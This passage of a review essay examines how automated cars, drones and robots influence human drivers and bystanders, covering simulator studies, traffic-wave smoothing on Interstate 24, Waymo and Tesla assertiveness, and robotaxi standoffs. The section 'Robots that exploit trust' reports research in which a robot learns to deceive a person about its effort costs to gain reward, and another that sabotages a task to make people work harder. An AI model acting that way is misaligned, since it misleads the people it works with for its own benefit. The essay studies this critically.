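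It is also unclear whether unpredictability made the difference. A drone that sometimes lets people come very close before it backs off will reverse less on those occasions, even if people ignore it. The study needed a third drone that *always* backed off late, which would have been bold but easy to predict. If people had kept yielding to it, the entropy term would have been unnecessary.

### Thirty encounters with each planner

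The driving study tested the full planner, which has no entropy term. Twenty people of about college age, sixteen of them men, drove in the simulator on a highway and at an intersection. Each person encountered each of three versions of the automated car 30 times in each setting, for 180 encounters in all. One version used the leader-follower planner, another used that planner with random noise added to the car's controls, and the third used the new planner. All three had the reward from the first experiment.

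At first, all three cars slowed drivers down on the highway and got them to yield at the intersection. Over the 30 encounters, drivers found ways to get past the leader-follower car and the noisy car, but the car with the new planner still crossed the intersection ahead of them at the end. In both settings, drivers made less progress against it than against either of the others (*p* < 0.001), and it earned a higher reward. It also had fewer collisions than the others at the intersection, but on the highway it had about as many as the noisy car (*p* = 0.87), perhaps because drivers could keep weaving between lanes to get past.

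These *p*-values make the results look more certain than they are. The main tests appear to treat the 600 encounters with each planner in each place as separate observations, although they come from only 20 people. The difference between the planners is probably real for these participants, but 16 of the 20 had played racing games, and drivers who are older or less used to video games might adapt more slowly or give up trying to pass.

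Participants rated the car with the new planner as harder to predict than the other two, and said they had changed their driving more in response to it. The added noise didn't have this effect. A car that wobbles slightly as it merges is still obviously merging, and drivers only need to know that it will merge to plan around it.

### Does lasting influence require unpredictability?

The car in the driving study wasn't rewarded for being hard to predict, so its unpredictability probably came from planning against people who adapt. This is better evidence of a link between such planning and unpredictability than the drone study, where the designers built the unpredictability in. But the three planners also differed in other ways. The new one adjusted to its estimate of each driver, which the driver couldn't see, and the random sampling in its calculations may have added some variation. Researchers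 could test whether unpredictability itself mattered by having the same car announce each move in advance and seeing whether drivers still yielded.

The opposed goals matter more than the small sample, because unpredictability can help a car whose goal conflicts with the driver's but can hurt both when their goals agree. Suppose the car's goal is to block a driver coming up behind it on a two-lane road. If the driver knows which lane the car will take, they use the other one and are never blocked. If the car chooses at random, it blocks them half the time. If the car's goal is instead to stay out of the driver's way, it is never in the way when it is predictable, but it is in the way half the time when it chooses at random.

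*Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) gives the example of a household robot that tells people its cleaning schedule, so they can plan around it or change the schedule. The drivers in the simulator were also planning around a robot when they learned to get past the leader-follower car. This counts as a failure of the car's influence, but it also means drivers can avoid something they don't want.

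Most traffic falls between these two cases. Two drivers who want the same gap compete for it, but both want to avoid a crash and to know early who is going first. Chung and colleagues simulated repeated lane changes with payoffs estimated from recorded traffic, and cooperation increased over time. A car rewarded only for slowing somebody down is therefore a poor model of ordinary driving, though it may be a fair model of a car sent to enforce a speed limit.

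Predictable influence can also last if refusing it brings a penalty. The car on the bridge punished bullying the same way each time, and most bullies eventually stopped. Waymo's experience on public roads seems to support this. Highways News' *Driverless taxis "beginning to react like humans" in San Francisco* reports the company's view that assertive driving makes a car "more predictable". The leader-follower car lost its influence because drivers learned they could pass it without much penalty. Hiding the car's intentions is only one way to prevent that.

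A later paper, *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), describes a planner that manages this conflict over repeated lane changes. It explicitly weighs influence against trust, within a strict limit on how much worse the car may do at its own task. The designer still has to decide how much trust the car may give up for a given amount of influence, and drivers have no say in that choice.

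### Robots that exploit trust

A robot can be easy to predict and still mislead people. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, studied people who assume that a robot acts only to pursue its goal, and not to influence what they think of it. Their example is a robot and a person laying a table over two turns. Each can carry up to two plates per turn, but not at the same time as the other. Both want plenty of plates on the table and would prefer the other to carry them:

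reward = plates on the table − effort cost × (plates carried in a turn)², added up over both turns

The penalty per unit of effort is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. The person doesn't know the robot's penalty and has to infer it. Carrying two plates instead of one adds 1 to the reward but quadruples the effort, so a straightforward robot would bring only one plate if its penalty were above one third. This robot's penalty is lower than that, but it still brings only one plate. The person concludes that carrying is hard for it and fetches two more.

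| | Plates on the table | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person knows the robot's cost | 4 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Person takes the robot's behaviour at face value | 3 | 2.8 | 2 |

The robot gains 0.4, the person loses 2, and the table ends up missing a plate. The robot came to deceive the person by maximising its reward with a model of how people learn from its actions, without being programmed to deceive. Suspicion helps only if the person already knows something about such robots. In the example, a suspicious person who expects low effort costs isn't fooled, but one who thinks a wide range of costs equally likely is fooled.

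Losey and Sadigh then had ten people balance a pole on a moving cart with help from a robot. One version always helped, while the other started by tipping the pole the wrong way to get the person to take over. People did more of the work with the second version, and the pole stayed up for less of the time. They felt they understood both robots about equally well (5.05 against 5.45 on a seven-point scale, *p* = 0.38), but they wrongly believed that the second robot's goal was not to keep the pole upright. So asking people whether they understand a robot is a poor way to check whether it has misled them.

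The researchers wanted to help patients in rehabilitation, who recover better if a robot doesn't do everything for them. In one of their simulations, a robot that began by pulling a table away from its destination reduced effort and error for both sides. But a therapist could simply tell the patient that the robot will sometimes hold back. The study is old, and each person had only five attempts with each version, so it doesn't show whether the trick still works once people have had time to figure it out.

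### Robots that teach

When a robot shares the person's goal, it can influence them by making their beliefs more accurate. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, gave a robot arm this objective:

robot's reward = −(error in the person's model of the arm)² − (change to the person's command)²

The first term rewards the arm for correcting the person's idea of how it moves, and the second for interfering as little as possible. The researchers fitted a model of how people learn to data from 12 volunteers, then tested the arm on ten others. Participants used hand gestures to steer the arm around four points on a table while the software made it drift to one side. Their commands were closer to the best possible ones with the teaching arm than when they learned alone (*p* = 0.001).

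This is almost the opposite of the entropy term. In all but one of the simulated settings, the arm stopped intervening once the person understood it well enough, so its fading influence was a sign of success. Its behavior wasn't entirely straightforward, though, because it exaggerated its drift at first so that people would notice it. A driving instructor might do something similar, but would normally explain it afterwards.

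Influence that is meant to help can still be objectionable. In another simulation, the robot had information that only one of three trays had room for an object, and it steered the person towards wanting that one. It did so because this reduced the help it would need to give later, though Tian and colleagues had not rewarded it for changing the person's mind. They assumed that the robot's judgment was better than the person's, which is reasonable about whether a tray is full but much less so about a driver's choice of speed or route.

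### Are drivers on real roads adapting?

Drivers seem to treat some automated cars differently, but this doesn't show that repeated encounters changed them. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) reports a field test in the Netherlands in which a hidden human drove the "automated" car. The 18 participants accepted smaller gaps in front of the car when they could recognise it, and merged closer in front of it after overtaking. The researchers also gave them positive or negative information about how the car behaved, so, as Mohammad and colleagues suggest, the participants may have been acting on what they had heard rather than what they had learned by driving.

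Alhuraish and colleagues found that drivers cut in closer to Waymos, but their recordings have a similar limit. Each lasts only 9.1 seconds, so it can't show how often a driver had encountered a Waymo before. Waymo's cars also keep larger gaps in front of them, which may affect where people cut in regardless of what they believe about the car.

Changes in average behaviour can also mislead, because a change in the mix of traffic can look like drivers adapting. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, had 63 people drive in a simulator as the share of automated trucks rose from 20% to 80%. Average gaps changed because drivers always left more room behind trucks, and the share of their following time spent behind trucks rose from 8% to 48%. Their gaps behind any one type of vehicle didn't change. The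 trucks weren't designed to influence drivers, so the study doesn't contradict the decay that Sagheb and colleagues found.

To measure adaptation, researchers would need to follow the same drivers over months and track updates to the cars' software. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) reports that such data don't yet exist at scale. For now, the evidence that influence decays comes mainly from simulators.

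Alhuraish and colleagues nonetheless ask whether regulators should let automated cars vary their behaviour a little, so that drivers can't exploit them as reliably. The driving study suggests that small variations wouldn't be enough, since drivers learned to get past the noisy car. The drone varied when it gave way. That is harder to justify on a public road, where someone who misjudges the car may already be in front of it.

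## Slowing the drivers behind to smooth traffic waves

In the long-term experiments, drivers learned to get past a car that kept merging in front of them. On a crowded highway, drivers often can't pass, so a driver behind a slower car has to slow down however well they know its habits, and so does everyone further back. Traffic engineers have used this to smooth stop-and-go waves, in which cars repeatedly brake and speed up although nothing is blocking the road. They aim to benefit the whole queue, and most of the people in it never find out that anyone influenced them.

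### How a steady car absorbs a wave

A wave can start when one driver in dense traffic brakes slightly. The driver behind reacts late and brakes a little harder, and the braking gets harder from car to car until somebody further back has to stop. Cars pull away from the front of the jam while others join the rear, so the jam travels backwards along the road.

A driver can absorb the wave by holding the average speed of the traffic ahead. Suppose the car in front drives at 15 metres per second for 20 seconds, then stands still for 20 seconds. A follower at a steady 7.5 metres per second falls 150 metres behind, then closes the gap while the other car is stopped. Both cover 300 metres in 40 seconds, but neither the follower nor the drivers behind brake. They lose no time, provided nobody moves into the gap.

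Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested this with 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres around. They told the drivers to behave as if in rush hour and to catch up whenever a gap opened. Waves appeared within three minutes in all three experiments, without any junctions or lane changes to cause them. The researchers then changed how one car drove. A person always steered that car, so the system counts as driver assistance.

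In the first experiment, the software aimed for a target speed that an observer chose. It held that speed if the gap ahead was above an upper limit, stopped if the gap was below a lower one, and blended its target with the leading car's speed in between. Each limit grew as the car closed on the one ahead:

limit = base distance + (closing speed)² / (2 × deceleration)

At equal speeds the limits were 4.5 and 6 metres. When the car was closing at 3 metres per second, they rose to 7.5 and 15 metres. In the second experiment, a trained human driver held a target speed without software. In the third, software calculated the target from the car's average speed over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap.

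| Control of the car's speed | Spread of speeds | Fuel use | Hard braking per car per km | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, given a target | −80.8% | −42.5% | 8.58 → 0.12 | +14.1% |
| Trained human, given a target | −49.5% | −22.1% | 9.50 → 2.27 | +9.8% |
| Software, finding its own target | −54.7% | −28.1% | 9.66 → 2.47 | −2.5% |

The figures overstate the method's benefit because they compare the best period under control with the period when waves first appeared. The increase in traffic flow is especially doubtful. In the first experiment, the track carried 2,085 cars an hour in the best controlled period but 2,133 after the researchers switched the software off, so the increase may only reflect drivers speeding up over the session. The fall in braking is more convincing, since the wave came back when the control ended.

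The human driver's result matters for judging this kind of influence because it shows that people can also smooth a wave if they are patient and estimate the average speed well.

### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

The ring had one lane, and nobody was allowed to overtake. In November 2022, a consortium of universities and carmakers tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, a four-lane commuter road that carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the test. The team hired over 150 people, including students, security guards and delivery drivers, to drive 100 cars in the morning rush hour. It expected the cars to make up only 1–3% of the traffic.

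A central server set target speeds for each part of the road. It combined the cars' own reports, which arrived every second, with commercial traffic data that was about three minutes old. On 97 of the cars, a small computer then adjusted the ordinary cruise control by electronically pressing the buttons on the steering wheel. The researchers had trained its software in simulation with a reward that penalised

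- hard acceleration and braking,
- departures from the server's target speed,
- the average fuel consumption of a group of vehicles,
- gaps that were too small or too large.

The reward included other people's fuel use but, unlike a courtesy term, not the delay to any particular driver. The designers limited that delay separately by preventing the software from setting the cruise control more than 15 mph below the car's recent speed, or below 20 mph at any time. Lee and colleagues give "social acceptability" as one reason for these limits, which means the engineers estimated how much slowness other drivers would put up with.

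The published results don't include an overall effect on fuel or delay. Lee and colleagues describe one wave that shrank as two controlled cars passed through it, grew as four cars with their controllers off passed through, and shrank again behind several cars with active controllers. They also point to an area of high fuel use where all the controllers were off. But heavy congestion may have caused the controllers to switch off, rather than the other way around. Controllers were active only 38% of the time on one day and 78% on the next, partly because the hired drivers grew more comfortable with them.

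*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) measured one car from the same test more closely. The car ran different software, which controlled acceleration directly. As it drove through a wave, speeds varied 52% less among the cars up to 400 metres behind it than among those ahead. Waves in a lane without a controlled car continued undamped. The reduction fell to 11% across all cars up to 1,200 metres behind, and there was none across all cars up to 1,400 metres behind. This is good evidence that one car can calm the traffic just behind it, but it comes from one wave on one morning.

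In *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) used nine weeks of rush-hour data from the same road to estimate how much smoothing the waves could reduce emissions. For each reconstructed trip, they computed a smoother one that started and finished at the same times and places and never fell more than 0.1 miles (160 metres) behind the original. The smoother trips would cut carbon dioxide from passenger cars by 9.8% to 14.1%, depending on the lane, and trucks could save about twice as much. These figures assume that every trip is smoothed, so a few controlled cars would save less. According to Ji and colleagues, the ring's 42.5% doesn't carry over to highways because the ring had about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as a real road.

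### Drivers who fill the gap

A car has to leave a gap ahead of it to absorb a wave, and other drivers can move into that gap. Ji and colleagues say smoothing can require a gap of up to 0.2 miles. They cite field experiments in which large gaps encouraged some drivers to cut in and others to tailgate, and note that most earlier studies assumed the gap would stay open.

Each car that cuts in ahead of the controlled car puts everyone behind it one place further back. In a lane carrying 1,800 cars an hour, each place adds two seconds. Ten cut-ins would therefore delay the drivers who stay behind the controlled car by 20 seconds each, while the people who changed lanes would benefit. The smoothing may still save fuel overall.

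Cut-ins also disturb the traffic flow that the car is meant to smooth. Alhuraish and colleagues found that a Waymo slowed by a median of 2.4 km/h in the two seconds after somebody cut in front of it, compared with 1.4 km/h for human-driven vehicles. On Interstate 24, a close cut-in could switch off the controller on Hayat and colleagues' car. Engineers did plan for cut-ins, and *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes tests against simulated drivers whose chance of cutting in depended on the gap's size and the speed of the car ahead, with probabilities fitted to data from the same highway. Lee and colleagues' software for cars with direct control of acceleration softened the braking after a cut-in if it calculated that the new gap was safe.

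### Why studies of automation disagree

These cars were built to smooth traffic, but ordinary automated cars may do the opposite. In *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (November 2026), Lyu, Guo and Roncoli used recordings of human and automated driving to fit one model of how cars follow each other. In their simulations, automation increased traffic flow at medium and high speeds but reduced it at low speeds. Automated followers also tended to amplify slow waves, especially when several drove in a row.

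Lyu and colleagues think that studies disagree partly because researchers assume how drivers behave or use data from other roads. An apparent difference between human and automated driving may therefore be a difference between two datasets. Their explanation is convincing for simulations, but it doesn't settle what happens on Interstate 24, because their model omits lane changes and therefore cut-ins.

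Results from simulators can also differ from those on real roads. In Chen and colleagues' simulator study, drivers left more room behind trucks, so as automated trucks became more common, the share of following time that drivers spent less than 1.5 seconds behind another vehicle fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. But Chen and colleagues cite studies on real roads in which people followed trucks and vans more closely than cars, perhaps because they couldn't see past them, so the effect may even go the other way on real roads.

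### Sending some cars the long way round

A fleet can also influence which roads people take. Suppose 1,000 cars can use either a highway that takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it, or a longer road that always takes 30. If everyone takes the highway, the trip also takes 30 minutes, so nobody gains by switching. If 500 automated cars take the longer road, the highway takes 20 minutes. Human drivers save 10 minutes and the automated cars' passengers lose nothing, but each passenger could now save nearly 10 minutes by going back to the highway, so somebody has to persuade or pay them to stay on the longer road. If some human drivers were already using the longer road, some of them would move to the emptier highway and use up part of the gain, so a planner also has to predict their choices.

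Sadigh describes 2018 traffic simulations of networks like this, in which average delay fell by a factor of four when automated cars took altruistic routes. No one has shown a fall like that on real roads, and the comparison is between the worst outcome with selfish routing and the best with altruistic routing. Selfish drivers can end up in a good pattern or a bad one, because the same number of cars per hour can pass along a road quickly and well spaced or slowly and packed together. Sadigh notes that the best selfish outcome can also be far better than the worst, so altruism may account for only part of the fall.

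In a follow-up proposal, a ride-hailing company offers automated rides with different prices and delays, and learns how its customers trade money against time. It then sets prices to minimize total delay once human drivers have picked their quickest routes. Passengers can see the offers and turn them down, but the human drivers see only which road is faster and can't know that a company arranged it. They probably wouldn't mind a shorter trip. People who live along the longer road might mind the extra traffic, but the prices are set only to reduce delay.

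### Does a fleet need permission?

A red light makes some people wait so that others can move, and nobody asks each driver to agree. Wave smoothing has a similar purpose. Hayat and colleagues describe controlled cars as mobile replacements for traffic lights and toll gates. Individual consent would be impractical, because a driver fifteen cars back can't opt out without ending the benefit for everyone behind them. That driver also benefits. The mathematician Benjamin Seibold, one of the project's leaders, says in Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) that the benefits "apply to all vehicles on the road".

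A defender could go further and say that this needs no authorisation, because anyone may drive steadily and leave a large gap, as the trained driver on the ring did. The car doesn't mislead the people behind it, since it is travelling at the speed it appears to be, and on a highway they can usually change lanes.

This is right for one car, but the argument weakens when a server coordinates a hundred of them, because it then has a power over the road that no single patient motorist has. Lee and colleagues write that their planner's framework "allows for arbitrary objective functions". They chose efficient traffic flow, but a company could choose to shorten its own passengers' trips by holding back one lane so that its cars could move faster in another. In either case, the driver behind would just see a slow car.

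People accept traffic signals partly because they are visible and a public body is responsible for them. Neither reason applies to a private fleet, so the comparison with signals also supports authorisation. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes software, trained by reinforcement learning, that sets variable speed limits on the same Interstate 24 corridor. It has a similar purpose to the cruise controllers, but drivers can read a speed limit and know whom to complain to.

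A fleet that uses a shared plan to change the speed or route of everyone around it should therefore have approval from the road authority, but a person or a single car that drives smoothly needs none. The authority would set the objective, cap the delay and publish the results. The Nashville test already had some public involvement. It had public funding and support from Tennessee's transport department, which had also built the network of 276 cameras that recorded the surrounding traffic, so outsiders could check the effects. They couldn't do that if a company held the only data.

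Marking automated cars to tell drivers about the smoothing might change the behaviour it relies on. Chung and colleagues cite a field experiment in which people followed an automated car differently only when they could recognise it. A roadside sign could instead announce that smoothing is in operation without identifying any car. Some drivers could also choose to take part. In a simulation in *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022), calming traffic with automation alone required one in every four vehicles to be automated. When an automated car used data from two connected human-driven cars, one in twelve was enough. The connected drivers had a reason to share their data, because they had to slow down less.

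## Assertive cars on public roads and what people accept

The engineers in the Nashville test limited how far their cars could slow down because they had to guess how much slowness other drivers would tolerate. Companies that run automated cars in cities have the opposite problem of judging how hard a car can push before people object. Since 2025, Waymo has made its robotaxis more assertive, meaning they claim space or priority and rely on others to adjust. Tesla lets owners choose an assertive driving style.

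### Waymo's more assertive robotaxis

In the first half of 2025, people in San Francisco noticed a change in how Waymos drove. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025), drawing on the San Francisco Chronicle, reported that the cars had started to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. Most human drivers do the same, though it is technically against the rules.

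Waymo's managers have given several reasons for making its cars more assertive. David Margines, a director of product management, told the Chronicle that the company wanted people to reach their destinations a bit quicker, and that assertive drivers are more predictable because they do what others expect a human to do. Chris Ludwick, a senior director, told Bindley that passive cars disrupt traffic and that the change was "really necessary" for Waymo to expand in San Francisco. So the passengers, the traffic behind them and the company all stand to gain.

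Margines's argument about predictability is partly right. Bansal and colleagues' most selfless car wavered so much that people did worst against it, and a robotaxi that hesitates at every junction is probably just as hard to predict. But human driving habits differ in how much they help other people. Bindley describes a Waymo at a multi-lane four-way stop that set off with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn. Drivers on the cross street had to wait for the other car anyway, so they lost little and could see what was happening. Seconds later, the same Waymo changed lanes without signalling. Many people do that too, but it makes a car less predictable, so Margines's argument doesn't apply to it.

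Ludwick defends rule-breaking by arguing that rules can conflict. A driver shouldn't cross a double yellow line but also shouldn't obstruct traffic, and a human stuck behind a stopped delivery truck would go round it. He says Waymos now do this too. It is a sensible trade-off that benefits drivers queuing behind the Waymo, though any oncoming driver bears some of the risk.

The cars don't seem to go round obstacles consistently. Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, describes 23 Waymos held up behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco in November 2026, apparently because a double solid line stopped them passing. Perhaps there was too much oncoming traffic, or Waymo had changed its software again. Either way, a driver who had learned to expect Waymos to go round obstacles would have been wrong that day.

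Bindley recorded complaints from people in different positions. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, had just cleared the front of a Waymo at a crosswalk when it started to accelerate, which took him "off guard". Sophia Yen was driving behind two Waymos when they changed lanes together in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone do so. In San Bruno, two police officers pulled over a Waymo after they saw it make a U-turn beside a sign that forbade it. A Waymo employee apologized through the car's speaker, but at the time the officers couldn't cite a car that had no driver.

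Cossette Drossler, a San Francisco resident, heard from a friend that a Waymo had slowed at an intersection without stopping. Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully. Drossler does the same herself when she thinks it is safe to slow without stopping, and she doesn't want to be stuck behind a Waymo that stops completely on an empty street. But she doesn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge the risk. She objects more to the car's judgement than to the manoeuvre, and better evidence about safety could answer her objection.

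In December 2025, Waymo reported that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers. By November 2026 the figure was 95% over 271 million miles, according to Alvarez (2026, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*). So there is no sign that assertive driving has made the cars dangerous overall.

These figures don't show that assertiveness made the cars safer, as Margines told the Chronicle it had. Waymo updated its software in many ways over the same period and expanded to new cities. Serious injuries are also a poor measure of how assertive driving affects other people, because they leave out pedestrians who are startled and drivers who brake hard to avoid a collision. A much better test would be how often nearby drivers braked sharply before and after an update, which Waymo could publish because its cars record the vehicles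 around them.

### Tesla's driving styles

In most Teslas, Full Self-Driving (FSD) is driver-assistance software, and the owner can choose how it drives. An early version offered an "Assertive" profile that followed other cars more closely, changed lanes more often, and could roll through stop signs.

In early 2022, after meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to remove the rolling-stop feature through a software update. The feature let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour if the roads had low speed limits and the car detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla knew of no resulting crashes or injuries. The feature was meant to work only when nobody else was around, so it hardly counts as influence. The regulator still treated it as a safety defect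 because Tesla had programmed its cars to break a traffic rule.

Tesla went further in October 2025 with a setting called "Mad Max". Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* reports that the company had used the name in testing in 2018 but dropped it after a public outcry. Tesla says the setting has "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than its "Hurry" profile, as quoted in Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. The company promoted it on social media for drivers who were running late, according to EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025). Some drivers soon reported that their cars went over the speed limit.

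NHTSA asked Tesla for information about the setting, which is not a finding against the company. The agency also said that the person at the wheel is fully responsible for driving and for obeying traffic law, according to Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025).

This request is separate from a larger investigation that NHTSA had opened about two weeks earlier. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.88 million vehicles and concerns violations such as driving through red lights. The agency started with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). The count later reached at least 80 violations, 62 of them from owners' complaints, according to 32cars.ru's *NHTSA widens investigation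 into Tesla’s FSD after 80 traffic-law violations*.

The investigation has moved slowly. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for data on how well the software detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). Tesla obtained an extension to 23 February 2026 for some of its answers, saying in part that staff still had to check 8,313 search results by hand (NHTSA, 2026). In March 2026, Electrek reported that the investigation was still running, alongside one into driving in poor visibility and another into how Tesla reports crashes.

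Most of what NHTSA is investigating looks like error, such as a car misreading a red light, rather than an attempt to make other drivers give way. The "Mad Max" setting raises a different problem because the owner asked for the speed and the lane changes. The owner saves a few minutes, while the drivers whom the car passes or cuts in front of are worse off and don't know that anyone selected a setting.

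Tesla could reply that impatient people already drive like this, and that software with cameras on every side may do it more safely. That could well be true for drivers who would have sped anyway. But the setting also makes aggressive driving easy for people who wouldn't have had the nerve or the skill, and Tesla decides how closely thousands of cars cut in.

Tesla's own robotaxis have no human driver to choose a driving style or take the blame. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition about roughly 1,000 of these cars. The petitioner alleges that they speed in school zones, and sent links to three videos as evidence. NHTSA opened a review on 9 October 2026 to decide whether to grant the petition, and its file lists four incidents and no crashes. Three videos are weak evidence of a pattern, but if the allegation is right, either the software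 is missing the signs or Tesla has set the cars to drive over the limit, and only the second would be a matter of driving style.

### Three robotaxis in a narrow street

An assertive car gets through because another road user gives way, but when robotaxis meet each other, they can all get stuck. An October 2026 video from Austin, Texas, showed a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a Zoox (made by Amazon's subsidiary of the same name) meeting on a street with parked cars along both sides, where none of them could pass. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) calls it the first three-way showdown on film.

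One of the three cars in the video, the Cybercab, did try to yield, although people shared the video as a case of all three refusing. The person filming said that the Cybercab reversed to make room while the Waymo kept moving forward, according to *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技. The Cybercab went back and forth several times without breaking the deadlock. So it isn't enough for one car to try to yield. It also needs space to move into, and the other cars have to detect that it is yielding and use the room it makes.

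快科技 attributes the deadlock to the companies' separate software. The cars can't communicate with each other, whereas human drivers would settle it with a glance or a wave. This may be part of the cause, but cars from a single company also get stuck. Hoodline's *Robotaxi Showdown Traps Drivers on Quiet San Francisco Block* (2025) describes three Waymos that stopped nose to nose on a narrow residential street and trapped the drivers behind them. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* reports another case.

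Identical software may even make a deadlock more likely. Suppose two cars face each other in a street wide enough for one, and in each round each car independently backs up with probability *p* or stays put. The deadlock ends only if exactly one of them backs up:

chance of ending the deadlock in a round = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

The cars never get through if *p* is 0, because both always stay put, or if *p* is 1, because both always back up and then advance together. At *p* = 0.5, they have an even chance of getting through in each round and need two rounds on average. Computer networks use a version of this method, in which two devices that transmit at the same moment each wait a random time before trying again.

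The drone described earlier was harder for people to plan around because it varied when it backed off. Here, a random delay would help both sides, because each gains more from ending the deadlock than from going first. A fixed rule would be better still, such as having the car closest to a gap between the parked cars back into it. People could learn and use that rule too, whereas a random delay would only look like hesitation to them.

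A second Austin incident shows that a car programmed to yield can't always resolve a standoff. In early November 2026, a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and stopped head-on in front of a Cybercab, according to an X post by the Cybercab's passenger. Nobody was hurt, and Alvarez treats the scene as a joke. The Cybercab was in its own lane and couldn't back up because another Waymo had already pulled up behind it, so only the Waymo that had made the mistake could free it.

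When most other drivers are human, they often make room for an assertive robotaxi by braking, reversing or waving it through. Austin already has three robotaxi fleets, and human drivers will become a minority on some streets. A driving style that Waymo tuned around people who accommodate its cars may then work less well.

### Braking is not agreeing

"Acceptance" can mean liking, trust, compliance or consent, and evidence for one is often used as evidence for another. A company could, for example, take people making room for its cars as proof that they accept them. People *like* a manoeuvre if they prefer it to something else the car could do. They *trust* the car if they expect it to behave safely and are willing to depend on this. They *comply* if they do what the car's plan needs, such as braking. They *consent* only if they agree, understand roughly what they are agreeing to, and could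 have refused.

A driver who brakes for a car that is halfway into their lane has complied, but they had no safe way to refuse and may dislike it. They may not even trust the car, since people also brake for cars they think are dangerous. The pedestrian Bindley describes kept walking past a Waymo that startled him, but that doesn't show he approved of it.

### Passengers prefer a gentler ride

Passengers are the easiest people to ask, because they have chosen to be in the car. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested the common assumption that people want a car to copy their own driving. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. In a later session, they rode as passengers through parts of the same route while the car drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own.

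The researchers didn't tell the students that one of the driving styles was their own. They changed the scenery and smoothed the recorded steering so that the students wouldn't recognise their own driving. They scored each style on measures such as the distance to the car in front and the speed through a turn.

On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (*p* = 0.012). Nine of the 15 preferred a style different from their own in at least one of the four tests, mostly without realising it. People seem to want a car that drives the way they think they do. In each test, between 80% and 93% of the students chose the style they *believed* was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% failed to identify their real style.

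The preference for a car more cautious than one's own driving depended on the situation. It was clear when a slow car ahead forced a lane change in front of fast traffic, and when the car stopped at a light before turning left. In another lane-changing test, the preference was slightly reversed because several students had driven more cautiously than any of the cars, so even the defensive car they chose was less cautious than they were. The study is old, the *p*-value appears to have been calculated as if about 60 ratings from 15 people were independent, and the simulator didn't move, so participants couldn't feel the braking.

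A bigger limitation for judging robotaxis is that the students in the simulator had nowhere to be, so a gentle ride had no downside for them. Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos when Bindley interviewed her, used to avoid them for trips downtown, partly because one had left her stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now happily takes them there, though they sometimes startle her by passing very close to other cars. She doesn't seem to like those moments, but she knows how the cars drive and keeps booking them, which is fairly good evidence of consent.

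*Please let me merge* (Ehrhardt, 2025) tested a system in which two connected automated cars agree that one will slow down so that the other can join a motorway. People in the car that slowed accepted a small loss of speed, but acceptance fell with medium and larger losses. A manufacturer could therefore give some weight to other drivers' convenience without annoying its customers, but probably couldn't make its cars give way every time.

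Ehrhardt also tested a display that told the occupants why their car was slowing. They wanted the display, and it increased their trust in the system, but it made only a small difference to whether they accepted the manoeuvre.

### Drivers beside a motorway slip road

*Comparing implicit communication via longitudinal driving dynamics* (Ehrhardt, Merat and colleagues, 2024) is one of the more careful studies of the drivers around the car. It compares 32 people in a German simulator with 27 in a British one, all young and mostly men. Each British participant went through 12 merges. In six they joined the motorway from a slip road, and in the other six they were already on the motorway when another car was trying to join.

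The other car matched the participant's speed so that the two travelled side by side, then sped up to 130 km/h, held its speed or slowed to 50 km/h. In half of the merges, it had a band of turquoise light around it, which the researchers had told participants meant that software was driving. After each merge, participants rated how cooperative the other car had been, from 1 to 7, and how critical (roughly, how dangerous) the situation was, from 0 to 10.

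The results were clearest when the participant was already on the motorway. Participants in both countries rated the merging car as more cooperative and the situation as less critical when the car slowed down than when it sped up or held its speed (*p* < 0.001). Their actions in response didn't always match those ratings.

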